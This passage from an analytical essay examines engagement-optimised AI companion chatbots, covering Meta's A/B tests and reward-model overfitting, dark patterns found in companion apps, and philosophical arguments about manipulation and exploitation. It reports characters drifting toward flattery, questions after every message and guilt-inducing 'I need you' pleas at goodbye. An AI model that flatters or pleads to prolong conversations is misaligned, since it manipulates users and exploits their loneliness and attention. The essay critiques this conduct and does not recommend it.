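| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but by their own figures six did. In four of those six (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14), both gains were statistically significant. Version 11 mostly got active users to do more, while version 14 had the largest effect on how many days people came back.

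If every gain lasted and the gains multiplied, eight versions would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. Those figures are probably too high. A week is short enough that people may just be trying out a character that has started to behave differently, and Nie and colleagues say the model wasn't the only cause of the overall growth in use.

Some of the changes were plain improvements. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. The team also largely stopped the model from answering Hindi speakers in English. A character that stays in role and speaks the right language will probably get more use without tricking anyone. The A/B tests don't separate these gains from gains due to replies that are merely hard to leave unanswered.

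### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons in the reward model's scoring of public conversations, more than any other public version. But people used it on no more days than its predecessor and sent less. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, saying that training had pushed the model towards kinds of reply that the reward model scored unreliably, so its scores kept rising after the replies had stopped improving. The drop in the internal win rate to 43.7% was a warning sign.

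They also blame heavy use of emoji, but the evidence is mixed. In the figures at the end of their paper, 16.7% of version 12's replies contained an emoji, compared with 20.2% for version 10, which did well.

After this failure, the team set a ceiling of 65% on the win rate and aimed for 60%. They write that versions 13 to 15 kept to it, but version 14 won 68.1% of public comparisons when scored by the main reward model and was under the ceiling only when scored by the second, at 64.0%. Version 14 also had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also exceeded 65%. A better warning sign may be the gap between the two win rates, which was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. With only one clear failure, either rule is a guess. Both rules concern how far to trust the reward model and don't limit engagement itself.

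### What the models learned from users' reactions

Besides the annotators' judgements, Meta used what people did after reading a reply. Its engineers trained models to predict several reactions, including hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down. The prediction closest to engagement is p(continue), the probability that the user continues the conversation within ten minutes of a reply.

Only p(continue) and the thumbs-up model were consistent enough to use. The team used both as extra scores to rank candidate replies before fine-tuning, so a reply that seemed likely to get a quick answer was more likely to become a training example for the next version. They kept both out of reinforcement learning, where the chat model could more easily have exploited their mistakes.

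Nie and colleagues found many mistakes in what models learned from users' reactions. People often gave a thumbs up to an answer but not to the useful clarifying question before it, so the model learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. People also often gave a thumbs up at the end of a chat, while saying thanks and good night, and the model came to favour flattery. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had a different balance of positive and negative reactions from others, so a model could score well by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the reply. The models also gave too much weight to how happy the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

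The two signals that Meta kept may conflict when a user says goodbye. A warm good-night could earn a thumbs up, but a reply that prompts another message would score higher on p(continue). Nie and colleagues don't report which signal outweighs the other in such cases.

A model can also develop habits that are not rewarded. In one experiment, the engineers removed all emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so emoji could not affect the score. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because the model was copying the style of earlier messages. If a character begins to plead or flatter, the cause may be the reward or the conversations it was trained on.

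Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but their paper has no measure of users' wellbeing, such as whether they felt less lonely, slept worse or were glad of the time they had spent. It reports safety checks, needless refusals and preachy replies. It also reports that the share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% to 63%, but this describes the character's mood, not the user's. Chai's paper doesn't measure users' wellbeing either.

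### The app around the character

Training is only part of what brings people back. Rauh and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin audited everything on the screen in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They chose these five from a list of more than 130 apps because they had the most users among those built around simulated relationships and customised characters. One researcher followed a script on a factory-reset phone, setting up an account, using the free features, then paying for a subscription and cancelling it. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. Two team members then independently reviewed most of the recordings and compared their findings.

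The researchers recorded 276 instances of dark patterns. In 87, the app hid, delayed or distorted information, often about prices. Another 100 concerned how the app presented choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". The other 89 fitted neither group. The researchers disagreed on these about 12% of the time, twice their average rate, often over whether an ordinary sales technique had become manipulative. Replika had the most instances in the first two groups combined, with 50.

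The team also counted 171 instances in which an app presented a character as human. The most common kind (61 instances) implied that the character had feelings, desires or bodily states like hunger. Another 46 implied that it could act in the physical world, for example by suggesting a walk together. The model generated 84 of the 171, the app's designers wrote 67, and the source of the other 20 was unclear. Retraining the model would therefore leave much of the human-like design in place. Designers can also write emotional pleas into buttons. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* describes the companion app Cute AI, where users who try to leave can choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly".

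The counts are better for showing which designs exist than for ranking the apps, because an app with more screens gives researchers more to count. The researchers examined one copy of each app in November 2025, so they couldn't see what happens after months of use. They set up their accounts as men looking for female characters, which may have affected what they saw. They didn't study how the designs changed users' behaviour.

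Several features turn the relationship into a game. Linky, Paradot and Replika give it a level, which rises as the user does certain things and unlocks features such as greater "intimacy". All three also give users in-app currency on their first visit of the day. Linky puts this daily reward on its subscription page, so users see the subscription offer again whenever they collect it. Linky and Paradot also reward users for turning on notifications.

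Other features suggest that the character has a life of its own. Replika's character keeps a diary of what it supposedly did and thought while the user was away, and some entries seem to invite the user to talk about a particular subject. Linky sends dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and it is often unclear whether a message comes from an AI character or another person. To turn the notifications off, users have to find at least four settings on two screens.

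### Which of these are variable rewards

Linky's card draws are the clearest case of variable rewards. Users spend in-app currency to draw random cards of varying rarity, as with a loot box. The app's slot-machine games work on the same principle. In both, though, the unpredictability comes from a game separate from the conversation, and that game would work much the same without an AI character.

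Unsolicited messages and diary entries are weaker variable rewards, more like social media likes than slot machine payouts, because checking more often doesn't produce more of them. Meta added a similar feature in version 10, when its characters began sending pictures nobody had asked for. Together with other changes, this raised breadth by 2.1%. The test doesn't show whether people liked the pictures themselves or the surprise of getting them.

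Daily payments are predictable, and so are levels if the user can see what raises them. Paradot sometimes raised a level suddenly and without explanation, which would make the reward unpredictable for the user even if the app followed a fixed rule. Pleas at goodbye work by making it unpleasant to leave, so they aren't rewards.

The character's memory and backstory are closer to the investment stage of Eyal's Hooked model, since the user would have to rebuild them in another app.

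### Is regenerating a reply like playing a slot machine?

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same message can get a different reply each time. M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon argue in *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces* (2025) that this could make chatbots addictive. According to the summary in *Four dark addiction patterns in AI chatbot interfaces including dopamine mechanisms* (2026), they compare this uncertainty to a slot machine's, and the word-by-word display of replies to the machine's graphics.

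The regenerate button fits the comparison best. Each press immediately produces a new reply, and the number of presses needed to get a good one varies, so this is formally a variable-ratio schedule.

A user who gets a good reply has no reason to regenerate it, at least until the next message, whereas a gambler who wins can go straight on to the next spin. The user can also improve the odds of a good reply by rewriting the message. Variation in replies isn't enough to make a conversation like gambling, since a friend's replies vary too.

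*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives little support to the idea that unpredictable replies keep people hooked. It describes the patterns proposed in earlier work as theorised and compares them with 334 Reddit entries by people who said they were hooked on chatbots. It reports a match for agreeable replies in 13 entries about companion-style use, and for instant feedback in two entries about seeking information. It doesn't list unpredictable replies among the matches, though one user attributed the appeal to the variety of responses.

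In Shen and colleagues' main explanation, the constant validation is predictable, unlike a slot machine's rewards. Users told them that they could get exactly what they wanted with almost no effort. This evidence can't rule out a slot-machine effect, because the entries come from people who chose to write about a problem, and people may not notice when uncertainty affects them.

Chai's thirty-day test gives some indirect evidence that pressing the regenerate button isn't a large part of what keeps people on the app. The reward model trained to avoid regeneration cut the share of replies that users regenerated by 7.9%, and thirty-day retention rose by 24.7%. If the button were a large part of the app's hold on people, making it less necessary should have lowered retention. More likely, most people press it because the reply was bad and are happier when they don't have to. A small group could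 still press it compulsively without noticeably changing the average.

The comparison with slot machines is still only an analogy, because none of these studies varied how unpredictable the replies were while keeping their average quality the same. A company could test this by giving one group of users replies of steady quality and another group a mix of excellent and poor replies with the same average quality. It could then compare how often people in each group regenerate replies, how long they continue after the good replies stop, and whether they wish they had stopped sooner.

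## The view that engagement shows what people value

People who run companion apps defend them by observing that people go back to what they enjoy. Readers stay up late because a novelist ended a chapter at a tense moment, players spend a whole weekend on a game, and a charming friend can make someone miss a train. Hardly anyone thinks the novelist or the friend has done something wrong. A dull character would do no good either, since an app can't comfort people who have stopped opening it.

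In a 2023 interview with a16z, a venture capital firm, Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer said that "entertainment is imaginary friends that don't know you exist". Viewers already grow attached to people on a screen who will never hear of them, so on this account a character that answers back improves on entertainment they already enjoy. Karandeep Anand, who became the company's chief executive in 2025, told CNN (2025) that AI could offer more powerful entertainment than social media or television, with people making up stories instead of just watching.

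### What makers say about companionship

In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, describes coming across the demand for companionship by accident. He had built chatbots for news and recipes that nobody wanted. Then his sister, who was learning to program, made a therapist bot, and the next day he found 20 active users spending an average of 20 minutes on the app. He concluded that people wanted to talk without being judged, including at 3am, when a friend might not text back.

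Twenty users is a tiny sample, but the story supports the defence because nobody had yet trained the therapist bot on engagement, and people picked it over the other bots on offer. Beauchamp's later claims are weaker evidence. He says that people with depression or eating disorders report that the characters help them, and that users don't feel the remorse he feels after 40 minutes of TikTok. But satisfied customers are probably more likely to tell a founder about their experience than people who left.

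Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025. He said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants something like 15, and that AI probably won't replace meeting people in person. Someone who says that only their AI companion listens to them may have nobody else to talk to without the app.

Not every maker cites engagement as evidence of value. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told Fortune (2023) that the company doesn't try to maximise engagement because it earns its money from subscriptions. She said it monitors whether users report feeling happier or less lonely, and nudges them to go out and meet people. In her talk *Can AI companions help heal loneliness?*, she argues for judging AI by human flourishing instead of clicks and screen time. Her position concedes much of what the critics want, although subscriptions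 also depend on people staying. Two years later, Rauh and colleagues still found daily payments and relationship levels in Replika.

Chai sponsored a podcast episode on a harder case, MLST's *Blurring Reality* (2025). According to a summary, it discusses what happens when a company trains a model to maximise engagement and the model starts ending every message with a question, which exploits people's instinct to answer. Beauchamp compares AI companionship to children's play with dolls, and argues that shutting down difficult conversations does more harm than allowing them within limits. The podcast's makers call the episode essentially an advert and acknowledge that the edit removed some of the possible negatives, so it is a better guide to Chai's defence than to the objections. A defender could add that good listeners also ask questions, and that users are free to ignore them.

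### The argument and its first premise

Behind these statements is an argument with two premises:

1. When people are free to leave, what they choose shows what they prefer.
2. What people prefer is the best guide to what is good for them.

So if people use a character more, that is evidence that it is good for them. Since this is only evidence and not proof, one unhappy user can't refute the conclusion.

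Economists call the first premise revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. The idea appeals because people often say one thing and do another, and doing something usually means giving something else up. Someone who spends an hour with a character, for example, has given up whatever else they could have done in that time.

But people choose for many reasons besides expected enjoyment. The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl out of good manners, though she would have taken one if there had been two. Her choice doesn't show that she would rather go without. Similarly, when users answer a character's question because ignoring it feels rude, their replies don't show that they wanted to keep talking. If the character asks a question after every message, the message count may rise even if users find the questions tiresome.

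Compulsion raises the same problem. In February 2026, Zuckerberg testified in a Los Angeles trial over whether Instagram and YouTube had harmed a young woman by addicting her as a child. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more* that he defended the "basic assumption" that people use something more when it is valuable to them. The woman's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked whether people also use something more when it is addictive. Zuckerberg answered, "I'm not sure what to say to that", and added that he didn't think it applied. Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026) notes that Meta and YouTube later lost the case.

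Lanier's question points to a gap in Zuckerberg's reasoning. He assumes that people use a product more when they value it more, but a company that treats rising use as a sign of rising value needs the reverse to be true, and it is true only if little else raises use. In the same testimony, Zuckerberg called time spent a proxy for Instagram's success against competitors, according to Duffy, Delouya and Miracle in *Takeaways*. Meta projected in its own documents that average daily use would grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. The extra six minutes could come from better videos or from people finding it harder to stop when they want to.

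Choices also reveal preferences only among the options people have. A lonely man who talks to a character every evening shows that he prefers it to an evening alone, but not that he prefers it to company or to a version of the character that lets him go at the first goodbye. Most users in an A/B test don't know that another version exists, so sending more messages to version B doesn't show that they would choose it over version A. A company could find out by letting people try both and choose.

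### Are preferences a guide to welfare?

A modest form of the second premise has wide support. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), a paper on the welfare of AI systems, relies on the view, common to many theories, that getting what one prefers correlates closely with being well off. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson argue that preferences are good evidence of welfare when people are choosing for their own benefit, know the relevant facts and judge them well. People usually meet those conditions when choosing between two films, but may meet only the first when deciding at 1am whether to answer one more message.

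Zuckerberg replies that outsiders are worse judges of an activity's value than the people doing it. He told Patel that if you think something is bad and the person doing it finds it valuable, then usually "they're right and you're wrong", because you haven't yet understood what they get from it. This has often been true. Eighteenth-century moralists who warned that novels would corrupt young readers mostly failed to see what those readers got from the books.

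Patel answered with a better objection, that people who use TikTok might not say they are happy with the time they spend on it. Zuckerberg's point about outsiders doesn't answer this objection, which relies on the users' own opinion. If people can prefer one thing while scrolling and another when they think about it later, anyone who defends engagement as a measure of what people value has to say which preference counts, because engagement records only the first.

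Someone may also value a character and still lose control of how much they use it. *Frictionless Love* (2026) analysed 248,830 Reddit posts to study the roles AI companions played. Users of coaches and guardians described practical benefits such as personal growth, but those roles were also more often associated with signs of addiction, including damage to offline relationships. The findings suggest that a character could be both valuable and addictive for the same person, but they can't show how common this is because the researchers inferred them from what people chose to post.

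### Does staying for months settle it?

Defenders have a good reply to the objections about politeness and compulsion. They say a long session may mean little, but people don't keep coming back for months to something that makes them unhappy. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg asked in court, of people who aren't having a good experience, "why would they keep using the product?" Beauchamp says "you can't cheat consumers", because a bored user can switch from Chai to Character.AI and back. This argument is stronger for companion apps than for social networks, where people may stay only because their friends do, though leaving a companion app can still mean losing a character's memory of past conversations.

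Chai's thirty-day test supports part of this reply, since the reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least.

A made-up example shows how far the reply holds. Suppose 1,000 people start using a character. Of these, 400 are glad of it, 500 are curious or too polite to break off, and 100 want to stop but find it hard. Each month, 10% of the first group leave, 50% of the second and 5% of the third.

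| Users remaining | At the start | After 6 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glad of the character | 400 | 213 | 32 |
| Curious or polite | 500 | 8 | 0 |
| Wish they could stop | 100 | 74 | 29 |

After six months, the share of users who are glad of the character has risen from 40% to 72%, as the defenders would expect. But the share who wish they could stop has also risen, from 10% to 25%, and after two years they make up nearly half of the remaining users. If these users left at 20% a month instead of 5%, they would make up less than 2% after two years. Retention therefore filters out politeness and novelty well. Whether it filters out compulsion depends on how quickly unhappy users manage to leave, which a retention figure doesn't show.

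Retention also can't show how people would have fared without the app. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that among 331 people still using chatbots at follow-up, heavier use was associated with less time with others in person and lower well-being, though unhappy people may use chatbots more. Looking only at satisfied regular users also leaves out people who quit because a character hurt them badly.

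Beauchamp calls thirty-day tests "insanely slow" and says Chai cut its feedback loop to about three hours by having 5,000 users rate each new model. Three hours is too short to find out whether anyone regrets the habit, and Meta's tests lasted only seven days. If months of use are the best evidence that a character is good for people, these companies are choosing between versions on weaker evidence.

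### Eyal's tests for designers

Nir Eyal, who created the Hooked Model, doesn't think popularity is enough. Nir and Far's *The Morality of Manipulation* gives designers two questions to ask before they build anything: would I use this myself, and will it materially improve users' lives? A designer who says yes to both is a "facilitator". A "peddler" believes the product helps people but wouldn't use it, and an "entertainer" would use it but doesn't claim it improves lives. A designer who says no to both is a "dealer", and Eyal calls that business exploitation. He has no moral objection to entertainers, since he thinks entertainment matters for its own sake.

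The first question has a practical purpose because, as Eyal explains in Adobe's *The Morality of Manipulation* (2017), designers who use their own product will know about its bad effects. This works best when designers resemble their users. An engineer with a partner and a busy schedule might chat to a character for ten minutes a day and never notice what happens to someone who has nobody else and chats for five hours.

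Sincere designers can also pass the test too easily, because Eyal lets them decide what counts as an improvement. He supposed that Zuckerberg and Twitter's founders would see themselves as facilitators. Once a designer passes, Eyal holds users responsible for overuse, arguing that a few people will always be at the extremes. But those few can account for a large share of an app's use, so a company that tunes its product to increase total use is partly tuning it to them.

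Eyal also proposes a stricter "regret test" in *Ask a Behavioral Scientist*, in which designers ask a representative sample of people whether they would still take an action if they knew everything the designer knows. If people would regret it, the technique shouldn't go into the product. A company whose character ends every message with a question would have to tell users that it trained the model on whether people reply, then ask if they still want the questions. Many might say yes. Replika monitors whether users feel happier, which is a step in this direction, but people can feel better after a conversation and still object to how the app prolonged it.

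### The case against paternalism

Paternalism means restricting people's choices for their own good. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may not do this to adults, partly because they know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else. He also thought it good for people to run their own lives, even when they run them badly. This second reason applies even if engagement isn't evidence of welfare. By this reasoning, a woman who talks to a character for three hours every evening should be free to do so, though she may be making a mistake.

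Users can resent protection they didn't ask for. When Replika limited sexual content in early 2023, some of its most devoted users were outraged, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*. Some had thought of the character as a partner, and the company had changed how the character behaved without their consent.

Mill argued that governments and meddling individuals should leave people alone. His argument doesn't settle what a company should build, and a company doesn't restrict anyone by declining to train a character to plead with users when they say goodbye. Zuckerberg's evidence suggests a middle course. He said that removing Instagram's beauty filters would have been "paternalistic", so Meta kept them in the name of free expression but didn't recommend them. A companion app could likewise offer a clingy character to adults who ask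 for one and leave it off for everyone else.

Most opponents of paternalism, Mill included, make an exception for children. Engagement figures are an especially unreliable guide to what children value, because children's choices are the weakest evidence of their values, yet children may be the users who return most often. Lanier showed the jury a 2020 Meta document in which 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. Some makers now accept the exception for children. In The Media Brain's *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, Anand says that the company closed its chatbots to under-18s in November 2025, and that he supports the GUARD Act, a proposed American law that would ban AI companions for minors.

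Deception is another exception. Mill thought it right to stop a man from stepping onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. Character.AI says it puts a notice in every chat that the character isn't a real person and that its words are fiction. The notice corrects one false belief, but a user can know that a character is invented without knowing that the company chose its replies to make the user write back. Mill was comparing people's knowledge of themselves with their neighbours' guesses, whereas a company that has tested replies on millions of people may know better than the user which one will keep them in the chat.

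The last exception is impaired self-control, and how many users it covers depends on evidence about whether people use apps more than they want to. Even where it applies, a company can respect adults' judgement by letting users set their own limit in the afternoon and enforcing it at midnight, rather than deciding for them how much use is too much. If the character then talks a user into another half hour, it overrides a decision the user has already made, so the company can't defend it by saying that adults should decide for themselves.

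## The view that holding attention this way is manipulation or exploitation

Suppose a guest wants to leave a party. One friend tells her that the last train runs at one, which gives her a reason to stay. Another hides her coat, which forces her to stay. A third says "fine, go, everyone leaves me in the end", which neither gives her a reason nor forces her. Philosophers use the word "manipulation" for much of the influence that falls between giving reasons and using force, but they disagree about what it consists of and why it is wrong. People who oppose paternalism can also object to manipulation, because it interferes with how adults run their own lives.

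Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging, sulking and making people doubt their own judgement. Most attempts to define what these tactics have in common appeal to hidden influence, trickery or pressure. The separate charge of exploitation is that someone profits from another person's weakness.

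### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Of these elements, only covertness is strictly necessary. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. People who know that someone is trying to sway them can take that into account, so the decision is still theirs.

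In a longer article, the three philosophers imagine someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of him tempt him openly, so they aren't manipulating him. Other friends, who know he worries about his weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. If he then decides not to drink, those friends have manipulated him, even though he agrees that he is better off.

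The same article discusses Uber drivers who try to log off and get a message that they are $10 short of making $330. The message resembles an AI character's plea when a user says goodbye. The philosophers conclude that it isn't manipulative, because Uber neither hides the pressure nor aims it closely at particular drivers. They would worry if Uber secretly timed its messages for when a driver had bills due. By the same reasoning, a stock plea that every user gets may be harmless, but a plea sent only to users who have told the character they fear being abandoned is more troubling.

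In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) objects that people often manipulate each other in plain sight. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She sees what he is doing but feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues would say that if she couldn't resist, he coerced her, and if she could, she acted on a bad reason. Klenk replies that on their view a salesman's trick stops being manipulation as soon as the customer sees through it. Whether the trick counts as manipulation then depends on the customer's alertness, which encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining companies.

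Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence, which means trying to get someone to do something without caring whether the method shows them any reasons to do it. A meditation app might send a reminder that explains why a quiet minute would do users good. On this view, the company is still manipulating them if it would have sent the reminder without the explanation, as long as more people opened the app. Almost any feature that a company keeps only because it raised retention in a test is therefore manipulative, however pleasant it is.

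### Faulty states of mind, and pressure

In a 1996 paper, Noggle argued that to manipulate people is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. Beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A guilt trip is manipulative because it produces more guilt than the situation deserves. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's account as influencer-centred because it applies the standards of the person doing the influencing. So on this account, a doctor who sincerely but wrongly thinks a patient should be terrified isn't manipulating him by frightening him.

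Nagging is hard to classify as manipulation under Noggle's 1996 test, because a teenager who asks for a new phone forty times hasn't given her parents a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. Some philosophers therefore count pressure short of coercion as a form of manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse, but it would be awkward. Coercion would require a threat so severe that no reasonable person could be expected to resist it.

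Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) argues that all manipulation, whether by trickery or pressure, works by inducing a mistake. When pressure works, the mistake is to act against one's better judgement. Parents make this mistake if they buy a nagging teenager a phone for the sake of peace while thinking it a bad idea. But they might reasonably decide that buying the phone is better than another month of nagging. They would then have made no mistake, even though the teenager's tactics would be the same.

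### Exploiting users with their own help

The business ethicists Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez argued in 2021 that social media companies exploit the users they addict. In their account, people are addicted when an activity dominates their thoughts, changes their mood, takes up more and more time, causes distress when they stop, brings them into conflict with themselves or others, and draws them back after they try to quit.

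Exploiting a weakness can be acceptable, as when a basketball player takes advantage of a defender's lapse of attention. Bhargava and Velasquez hold that exploitation is wrong when someone uses another person's vulnerability for their own ends in a way that disrespects that person. Addicted users are vulnerable because they crave the platform. They also can't easily avoid reminders of it, since they need a phone or computer for work and school, whereas a recovering gambler can stay away from casinos.

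Part of the disrespect is that companies make users contribute to their own addiction. A feed uses data that each user supplies to adapt to what keeps them scrolling, whereas a cigarette doesn't become more addictive by recording how its smoker behaves. Bhargava and Velasquez think this is more insulting than paternalism. A paternalist at least considers what would be good for people, while a company that uses their own behaviour to hook them treats their interests as if they didn't count.

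Chai and Meta also learn from their users' conversations, so a user's reply to a character's plea can become evidence that pleading works. But the methods these companies have published mostly improve one model for everybody, so the reply helps hold other people's attention more than the user's own. The version of the argument about individual users fits better where a character draws on stored notes about a user's fears and habits.

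Learning from users isn't always demeaning, since a library does it when it orders more of what people borrow. It depends on whether the company cares how the result affects them. The argument also applies only to people who are addicted or becoming so, which leaves out a contented user who stays a minute longer because a character pleads with them.

Bhargava and Velasquez add that companies can't justify addictive features by pointing to the benefits of social media, because people could keep in touch without endless feeds and unpredictable rewards. This argument works well against a character's pleas, since the app could drop them and still offer company, but less well against good writing, because the writing that makes a character funny and perceptive also makes it hard to stop talking to.

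### Four cases

The table applies each test to four hypothetical cases: a loot box with published odds, a 9 p.m. message warning that a 100-day streak will end at midnight, a character that answers a goodbye with "I need you", and a well-written character that people enjoy and that lets them leave.

| Case | Hidden influence? | Faulty belief, desire or emotion? | Pressure? | Exploitation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
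| Loot box | No, unless the company secretly adapts it to each player | Yes, if it makes players overrate their chances | No | Yes, of players who can't stop |
| Streak reminder | No | Only if it makes the streak seem to matter more than it does | Yes, mild | Only if the user is hooked |
| "I need you" | The words aren't, but the reason for them may be | Yes, a false belief or misplaced guilt | Yes | Yes, if the company profits from loneliness or attachment |
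| Enjoyable character | No | No | No | Only if the company is feeding an addiction |

Loot boxes show how a company can exploit players without manipulating them much. A player who knows the odds are 2% and buys a box for fun hasn't been misled, and nobody would have punished her for refusing. But if the company earns much of its money from players who wish they could stop, it is profiting from their weakness, even if every number on the screen is accurate.

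The company creates the streak and then warns the user that she is about to lose it. The warning puts pressure on her, though it is true and hides nothing. Under the account in Noggle's book, it would be manipulation only if she gives in against her better judgement, so the same message could manipulate one learner and help another.

The enjoyable character passes all four tests in the table, but it may fail Klenk's. If the company chose the character's jokes only because they raised retention, it didn't care whether the jokes gave users a reason to stay, even if they did give them one. Klenk can accept that this is manipulation because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. Anyone who uses his test therefore needs a further argument before condemning the company.

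### Simulated need and simulated care

A character's plea can make users feel that they are hurting somebody, whereas losing a streak may make them feel sorry for themselves. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises a 2026 working paper in which De Freitas argues that companions appear to need care as well as give it, so users can come to feel responsible for them. In one study it cites, Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked theirs below their human relationships. The same plea would probably have much more force coming from a companion than from a general-purpose assistant.

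A charity that raises money for a child who doesn't exist wrongs its donors even if each gives only a pound, because it uses their kindness and helps nobody. A character that says it will be lonely when the user leaves does something similar. After she closes the app, the model produces nothing for that conversation until she writes again, so staying another half hour relieves no loneliness except perhaps her own. The tactic also works best on considerate people, who aren't foolish to respond to what looks like distress.

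A character's appeal to stay is effective partly because it comes in the middle of a conversation, when people are in the habit of answering. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) warns that design choices can exploit such social habits, and that companies create a risk of exploitation when they design long-term interaction to build emotional bonds. A character can also refer to what the user has just told it. If a user has been describing a friend who stopped calling, "you're leaving me too" will be harder to dismiss than a notification with the same words.

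Simulated care raises a different problem, one of trust. Suppose a friend says he has missed you and urges you to stay for another coffee, and you later learn that the café pays him for every half hour you stay. He may have missed you, but you would trust his words less because he had a reason to say them even if they weren't true. Affectionate lines from a character trained to get replies deserve the same suspicion.

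Paid warmth isn't always deceptive. Waiters and therapists are friendly for a living, and their customers know it. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a particular relationship, which helps explain how a therapist differs from a company that advertises an AI friend. The therapist charges for the hour and ends it on time. The company invites people to expect that "stay a bit longer" has something to do with friendship, so it breaks its own terms if it trains the character to say this to retain users.

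### Does it help to know that it is an AI?

A user who chose her character's age and hair colour can hardly think it is a person. She may still be wrong about whether it feels anything, or about why it asked her to stay. Even if language models have feelings of some kind, as some people think they might, "I need you" is poor evidence of them, because the model would write much the same line for any character described as clingy.

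Knowing the facts doesn't always remove the feeling. Klenk imagines Zaire, an online marketer who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they appear, but she still begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Similarly, a user might believe that an AI character feels nothing and still feel guilty about leaving it. On Noggle's account, this can count as manipulation even though all the user's beliefs are true, because the guilt doesn't fit the situation.

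For Susser and colleagues, whether an influence is manipulative depends on what the person influenced knows about it. In their longer article, they argue that people don't need to understand the psychology of a graphic warning on a cigarette packet, as long as they are roughly right about why it is there. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would be hidden even though everyone could see the pictures. A user makes a similar mistake if she thinks a plea just expresses her character's personality, when the company has trained the model to get replies. Telling her about the training would correct the mistake, but she might still feel guilty about ignoring the plea.

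Fiction is a harder case, because people want stories to play on their feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives drama as an example of manipulation that may not be wrong at all. If someone is playing out a vampire romance and the vampire begs her not to leave the castle, the plea is part of what she came for. But when she writes that she has work in the morning, she has stepped out of the story. If the vampire begs her to stay then, the app is using a feeling from the story to keep her up later.

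### The objection that software has no intentions

Many philosophers, including Susser and colleagues, think manipulation requires an intention, and Noggle's 1996 definition is about what someone is trying to do. Suppose nobody at a company wrote a plea or asked for one. The engineers trained a model to get replies, and pleading happened to work. A defender could say the company only wanted a popular product and the model wanted nothing, so nobody manipulated anyone.

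One reply is that the company may not have known about the pleas at first, but it can find out, because engineers read transcripts, users complain and researchers publish audits. If it then finds that the version with pleas keeps more people chatting and decides to release it, people at the company have chosen the pleas for their effect, and Noggle's test applies to them. They probably don't believe that users owe a chatbot another half hour, so by their own standards the guilt the pleas cause is misplaced.

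Marcia Baron's argument leaves the company little room to avoid this conclusion by not looking at the transcripts. She argues that a manipulator needs only the aim of getting people to do something and recklessness about how. A firm that trains a model to prolong conversations and doesn't check how it does so has both. Klenk's account gives the same result, because it treats not caring as the whole of the offence. A small developer who tested carefully and missed a rare plea would be in a much better position than a large company that never tested.

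Another reply defines manipulation by its effect and how it works, without requiring intention. Some orchids have flowers that look and smell like female bees, and males that try to mate with them carry away pollen. Biologists call this deception even though no orchid intended it, since the resemblance exists only because it fooled bees. An AI character's plea that survives training because it keeps users from leaving has a similar history. Without a condition about why the influence exists, the definition would be too broad, because it would also cover a beautiful sunset that keeps people out later than they planned.

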